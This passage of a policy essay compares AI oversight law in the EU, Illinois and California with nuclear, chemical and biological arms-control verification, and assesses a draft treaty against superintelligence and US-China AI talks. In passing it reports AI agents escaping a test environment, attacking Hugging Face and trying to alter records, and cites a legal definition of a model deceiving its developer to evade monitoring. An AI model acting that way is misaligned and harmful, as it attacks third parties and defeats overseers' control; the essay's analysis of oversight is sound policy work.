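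The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the model and its source code, according to the Commission's summary of Article 92. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission may request safeguards. It may also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission's *Article 93*). No American AI law gives a regulator comparable powers.

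So far the AI Office has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

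Whether the act covers these incidents is disputed. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico). On that reading, the AI Office can act on an escape but not on the careless test that made it possible, much as if a biosafety inspector could enter a laboratory only after an outbreak.

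The Commission may soon test its position, as it reportedly plans to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps from January. It might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was examining the replies (*EU will offenbar formelle Untersuchungen gegen OpenAI und Anthropic einleiten*).

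### American state laws and the White House accord

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. Similar laws in California and New York don't require these audits.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register from 2027. From 2028 they must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. The developer must let the auditor see all the material it reasonably needs and must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days.

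The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including by following its own framework. The company still decides which capabilities count as dangerous and what to do about them. Unlike the voluntary thresholds, the law makes breaking the framework punishable, but a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would also have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

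Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. It covers deaths, injuries and harm on a catastrophic scale, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so OpenAI might have had to report it only if the agents' attempts to alter the record counted as that kind of deception.

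California passed two laws on AI auditors in September, but neither requires anyone to hire one. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that developers need not hire one, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary. A developer's main incentive to hire one is that a court may consider the audit as evidence if someone sues over harm. Under AB 1405, anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws must register from 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

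Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed the White House accord of 29 September, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

| Measure | Who is covered | Who inspects | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | The AI Office, or experts it appoints | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall |
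| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; audits only above $500 million in revenue | An auditor the developer hires | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who seek a state designation | A state agency checks the auditors | Loss of the designation |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling a covered AI audit | The same agency | Removal from the register and referral to prosecutors |
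| White House accord | Six signatories | An outside auditor | None in law |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a fine of 3 per cent of revenue would be $600 million. The largest Illinois fine for a repeat violation would be $3 million, or 0.015 per cent of revenue, so the Illinois law relies much more on publicity than on punishment.

### Laboratories and developers compared

The rules on biology apply earlier than the AI laws. A laboratory must register before it holds a listed pathogen, and a virologist must assess her experiment before she applies for funding. The AI laws attach most of their duties to a model's release or to an annual cycle, although the agents escaped during tests. None of these laws requires an inspection of the test environment in advance. A government could use the same computing-power threshold to require one, because a developer knows roughly how much computing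 power it will use before training starts.

AI developers and biology researchers first assess their own work, and the next reviewer is often not very independent. A virologist's colleagues sit on the university committee that reviews her work. The national board is officially an "independent third-party" body, but the funding agencies set it up and its members include government officials. In Illinois, an AI developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Select agent inspectors and the EU's AI Office are more independent because the laboratories and companies they oversee don't choose them.

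Few reviewers can stop the work they review. The Select Agent Program can suspend a registration, which makes further work with the pathogen illegal. The European Commission can have a model taken off the EU market, though the developer could presumably still use it internally. Under American research policy, the government can only withhold funding. An auditor in Illinois can write a damning report but cannot stop the company from releasing the model.

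AI law covers private actors better than the research policy does. It regulates companies directly because they build the leading models, whereas the research policy reaches private work mainly through institutions that also take federal money. But the Illinois law doesn't require an audit of developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and it doesn't apply to government agencies that train their own models.

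A licence that combined the best parts would require developers to register before training, as holders of anthrax must, and let a public inspector halt unsafe tests regardless of who funded them. Suleyman's proposal for prior permission comes fairly close. One good reason for caution is that inspectors know much more about securing a pathogen than about securing a thousand cooperating AI agents.

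### Cost and capture

In biology, oversight mostly burdens harmless work. According to Mondaq, institutions must evaluate all their life-science research, not just projects that already look risky, and train their researchers every year. The policy also contradicts itself on who needs a review committee. One passage requires a committee only where research could become dangerous, while another requires one at any institution with federal life-science funding. A small college that studies plant roots could fairly object to the second requirement. Exempting plainly harmless fields would help, though it would bring back something like a list.

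Cost is a weaker objection to auditing large AI developers. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The higher figure is 2 per cent of the revenue of one company at the Illinois threshold, and registration fees can recover part of the cost.

Opponents also doubt that the audits would be worth the money. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because AI auditing has no objective standards, and warned that a register without them would "breed distrust". A supporter replied that business depends on audited financial statements and that AI audits could earn similar confidence (Citizen Portal). The Chamber's concern is reasonable, because registration shows who did an audit but not whether it was done well. SB 813's criteria should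 help, but California has until January 2028 to write them, and the Illinois audit duty begins that same month, so the first auditors may have to start without them.

The other worry is capture, meaning that the regulated companies come to control their regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, and California's working groups on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies. Neither fact proves capture, since companies that already publish safety frameworks have an honest interest in making rivals do the same, and useful tests are hard to write without people who have built the systems. But auditors, like embedded evaluators, have a reason to be lenient with a company that can replace them.

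Accounting faced this conflict of interest earlier. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company, and after Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect auditors. California's register is a modest step towards similar oversight. A federal proposal described by DLA Piper (2026) would go further by having the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large AI developers, but the developers would still hire them. Having a regulator assign the auditor and charge the developer would address the conflict more directly.

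## International agreements and verification

A country's auditors have no power over laboratories abroad, so the most ambitious containment plans call for a treaty. Suleyman's plan includes an international AI Audit Authority, and ControlAI's plan needs institutions that could keep a ban in force for 20 years. Governments rarely give up something valuable on a rival's word, so such a treaty would also need verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons handle verification very differently.

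### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the declaration. Much of the work is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant that handles highly enriched uranium starts the year with 900 kilograms of uranium-235, receives 5,000, ships 4,880 and ends with 1,010. It should have 1,020, so 10 kilograms are missing.

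Uranium missing from a plant's accounts may only reflect measurement error. If the plant's measurements are off by half a per cent, the error on 5,000 kilograms is 25 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Accounting alone can't rule out a diversion at a plant that size, so the agency also uses seals and cameras to show whether anyone moved material between inspections.

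These methods work only on material and buildings that inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the IAEA regularly visited. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared activities, but each state has to accept it separately.

Iran also had undeclared facilities. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that an exiled Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency can only report such findings, so the UN Security Council had to decide whether to impose sanctions.

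In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and extensive monitoring in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying, and Iran then gradually stopped complying. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Inspectors had tracked Iran's compliance fairly well while the deal held, but they could not make either side stay in it.

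### Chemical weapons and surprise inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons for all its members, including the great powers. Under its definition, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if someone intends to use it as one. For routine checks, the convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 includes an ink ingredient that can be converted into mustard gas in one step. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

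Factories that handle more than set quantities of the chemicals listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules must declare it and may be inspected. Unlike an export list, the schedules apply even if the chemicals never leave the country.

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. Inspectors can arrive with as little as 12 hours' notice, and the accused state can't refuse. The 41-member Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31) vote to do so. This is one of the strongest formal powers in arms control, but no member used it in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared being wrong in public or being inspected in return.

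Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared a stockpile and gave it up for destruction, but kept some weapons and went on using them. Victims, doctors and videos made the attacks known, and OPCW investigators then confirmed them from samples and interviews. The organisation suspended Syria's rights in April 2021, but Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council.

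The situation changed only after the Syrian government fell in December 2024. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomes the restoration of Syria's rights and the destruction of 42 munitions in August 2026. It also accuses Russia of repeatedly using Novichok nerve agents. Russia can veto any punishment of itself, as it used its veto to protect Syria.

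### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In principle, its members must report on their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks, but nobody can enforce this, so reporting is voluntary in practice. Three full-time staff supported the convention when Wasil and colleagues described it.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Biopreparat, which ran from 1973 to 1991, employed more than 50,000 people, who produced large amounts of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments had a hint of the programme in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The programme's full scale emerged only after two senior scientists, Vladimir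 Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, defected in 1989 and 1992.

Biology is difficult to inspect because microbes multiply. Inspectors can track uranium by weighing it, but weighing is almost useless for anthrax, since anyone with a fermenter can grow a gram into kilograms and then clean the tank. Finding a fermenter doesn't prove a violation either, because the same equipment can make vaccines.

In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Its ambassador argued that a country could still hide violations at sites it did not have to declare, and Wasil and colleagues also mention fears that companies' secrets would be exposed. More intrusive inspections would address the first objection but worsen the second, so no single draft was likely to satisfy both. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same problem with model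 weights and training methods.

Talks resumed after a standstill of about 20 years. In December 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on measures to strengthen it, including compliance and verification, according to the American statement in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Einigung auf Expertengruppe zur Stärkung der Biowaffenkonvention* reports that the group had until the next review conference, five years later, to examine what a verification mechanism might look like.

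The Biological Weapons Convention's working group decides by consensus, the same rule that lets Russia block new controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2024 its members nearly agreed to set up new bodies to review scientific advances and help poorer states. In September 2025 President Trump promised the UN General Assembly an AI system to verify compliance with the convention, but he didn't explain what evidence it would examine. The convention still has no inspections, and its next review conference is due in 2027.

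### How the violations came to light

An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites, victims revealed Syria's use of chemical weapons, and defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Routine inspections didn't provide the first public evidence in any of these cases. This record may understate the value of inspections, since nobody can count the programmes that governments never started because they feared inspectors.

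After the first reports, inspectors in Iran and Syria turned accusations into evidence that other governments could act on. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union could simply deny the accusations. Wasil and colleagues conclude that strong verification is essential, which seems right, but the three cases suggest that a treaty also needs safe ways for insiders to report violations.

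### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to escape human control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full draft agreement in 15 articles. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

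The draft regulates training by the number of operations a run uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Prior approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from specific exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned, apart from specific exemptions |

The ban starts at 10²⁴ training operations, which is very low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴, so no one could legally train an equivalent model from scratch. The Illinois audit law starts at 10²⁶, a hundred times higher. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

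For a monitored run, the developer would have to show officials its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing, at the data centre, before it began. Officials could pause it later if the model showed worrying abilities.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, then update the register every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would still count until officials certified its destruction. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and countries outside the agreement would generally be unable to buy them.

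The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training across scattered, unmonitored sites. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, a number governments could plausibly track, but some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

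An Executive Council would govern these arrangements. The United States and China would be its first members, and each would have a veto. A technical body would handle the daily work. In an emergency, its director could act alone to change a threshold, but only for 30 days.

Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, a member could sabotage or seize another country's chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The other members would agree in advance not to treat a justified attack as aggression. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters first, and others could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

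### How well the older models fit

Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for nearly every article. They note that a precedent shows only that governments have accepted something similar before, not that it would work for AI. Several of their examples come from agreements between Washington and Moscow, including the 1987 INF treaty, which eliminated medium-range missiles, and the START treaties, which reduced long-range nuclear weapons.

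| Part of the draft | Closest older model | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons | At first, but the cap loosens as algorithms improve |
| Register of chips | IAEA accounting and START declarations | Well for large data centres, poorly for small clusters |
| Tracking new chips | INF inspectors at the gates of missile factories | Well, while few factories can make the chips |
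| Checking how chips are used | IAEA cameras and seals | Partly, because inspectors must tell one computation from another |
| Research limits | US nuclear secrecy law of 1946 | Poorly, since much of the knowledge is already public |
| Challenge inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention | Not for countries with a veto |
| Governing council | The IAEA's board | Loosely, as that board has 35 members |
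| Military enforcement | Attacks on weapons sites in Iraq and Iran | As a practice, but those countries had not agreed to it |

Counting chips is the strongest part of the comparison. A data centre with 100,000 chips uses as much power as a small city and is visible from space. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

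A hidden site can be small. On the draft's assumptions, 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, and 100 could do it in about four months. By the proposal's estimate, smugglers may already have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and sales records would be a poor guide to where they are.

Inspectors who know where a chip is would still need to find out what it is being used for. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, but a camera in a data centre would show the same racks whether the chips were answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Inspectors would have to measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work. Another option is to connect the chips with slow cables. With current methods, training needs much faster connections than answering questions does, so slow cables would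 make large training runs impractical without stopping ordinary services. Scher and colleagues admit that research on these checks is at an early stage.

A serious weakness of the draft's challenge inspections is that the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, whereas it takes 31 votes to stop one under the Chemical Weapons Convention. China and the United States, the two countries most likely to have a secret project worth inspecting, could therefore each block inspections on their own territory.

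Scher and colleagues rely on each country's intelligence services to fill this gap, along with protection and asylum for whistleblowers. The whistleblower rules improve on the nuclear treaty, which doesn't protect informants even though they have exposed violations in the past. But if a spy reported a secret project and the host country vetoed an inspection, the other side would have to choose between sanctions, an attack based on uncertain evidence, and doing nothing. Adopting the chemical convention's voting rule would help, though the United States and China might then refuse to join.

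### Why a fixed limit on computing power loosens

The amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, although enrichment methods improve. The computing power needed for a given AI ability falls quickly because researchers find better algorithms. The draft cites an estimate that this requirement falls by two-thirds each year.

After t years of such progress, a cap of C operations allows a model as capable as one that would have taken C × 3ᵗ operations at the start. The table applies this to the cap of 10²⁴. The third column shows how long 16 H100s, the largest group allowed outside monitored sites, would take to match the best model the cap originally allowed. The last column shows how small that group would have to be to keep the original delay of two years.

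| Years of progress | A run at the cap equals an earlier run of | Time 16 H100s need to match the original limit | Unmonitored chips that would keep the two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ operations | 731 days | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 244 days | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 3 days | 0.07 |

After a little more than four years, a training run within the legal cap could produce a model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations to train at the start. The technical body could lower the cap in response, but it would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips. Within about two and a half years, that limit would fall below a single H100, and inspectors would then have to monitor individual computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong to try.

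The draft restricts research for this reason. If the restrictions reduced the annual gain to 20 per cent, five years of progress would loosen the cap by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 243. But the research restrictions are the hardest part of the draft to verify. A few people with ordinary computers might find a better algorithm and tell nobody, much as a small team could grow a dangerous microbe. The chip limits resemble nuclear safeguards, but they stay effective only if people follow the research rules, and checking that they do is closer to the problem that made inspections fail in biology.

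The draft is also out of date in one important way. It mostly controls training, on the assumption that the models of August 2025 couldn't do much to advance AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could, a treaty would also have to monitor how people use them, which would be more intrusive. AI now visibly speeds up AI development at the leading companies, so a treaty negotiated today would probably need that monitoring from the start.

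### Would the leading powers bind themselves?

A common argument for more modest aims is that nonproliferation is the only arrangement with a precedent for a militarily decisive technology. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their bombs and agreed to stop other countries from getting them. They also promised to pursue disarmament, but more than half a century later all five still have nuclear weapons. By analogy, the United States and China might agree to keep advanced AI from everyone else while continuing to build it themselves.

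The bans on chemical and biological weapons are only partial counterexamples. Armies had found both kinds of weapon less useful than nuclear ones, and the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons despite the ban. The early ban on blinding lasers is a good precedent for timing, but those lasers were unlikely to decide a war.

Caps on the strongest powers are a better precedent. In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaties removed thousands of nuclear warheads, with inspections to check compliance. But every party kept a powerful force, and the limits lasted only while relations between the parties allowed. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty. Russia stopped inspections under New START, the last START treaty, in 2022. It suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty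 expired in February 2026.

The argument therefore seems right about what states have done so far. Superintelligence differs in that nobody has it yet, and a government may find it easier to forgo a weapon than to surrender one. Leaders' beliefs also matter. If they think superintelligence would obey whoever builds it first, they have a strong reason to cheat on a treaty, but if they think it would obey nobody, cheating makes no sense. In that case, the treaty would mainly have to reassure each side that the other understands the danger too.

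Other countries would need reasons to join. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA helps its members use nuclear energy and that the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry. The draft AI treaty offers its members access to chips but gives them no vote on the council that could order those chips switched off.

Progress can be slow even when many governments want a treaty. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the convention that produced the ban on blinding lasers. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they agreed in November to spend two more years developing an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding, although 163 states had supported a call to negotiate one.

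### The US–China dialogue

President Trump and President Xi Jinping took a much smaller step at their Washington summit in September 2026. The two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives November as the deadline for the next meeting. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government writes "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but the ministry didn't adopt it.

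On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, planned around a regional summit on 18 and 19 November, was meant to advance the dialogue. The American rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November.

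Neither the September texts nor Bessent's outline provides for verification. An alert channel can work without inspections because a government that reports an accident volunteers the information. But both countries must decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger could be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

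Triolo also said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The Illinois law and the EU's rules require this only in part, and no US federal law requires it across the industry. Even a company willing to report may not know in time that its systems were involved. OpenAI needed a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, the US government could have spent that week denying American involvement and believing the denial was true.

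Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September result may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. It partly matches the second of six stages in the gradual route that Scher and colleagues sketch towards their treaty. In that stage, the two governments open secure channels, tell each other where their large data centres are and give notice of major training runs. The September agreement provides for a channel but doesn't require either government to disclose data centres or announce training runs.
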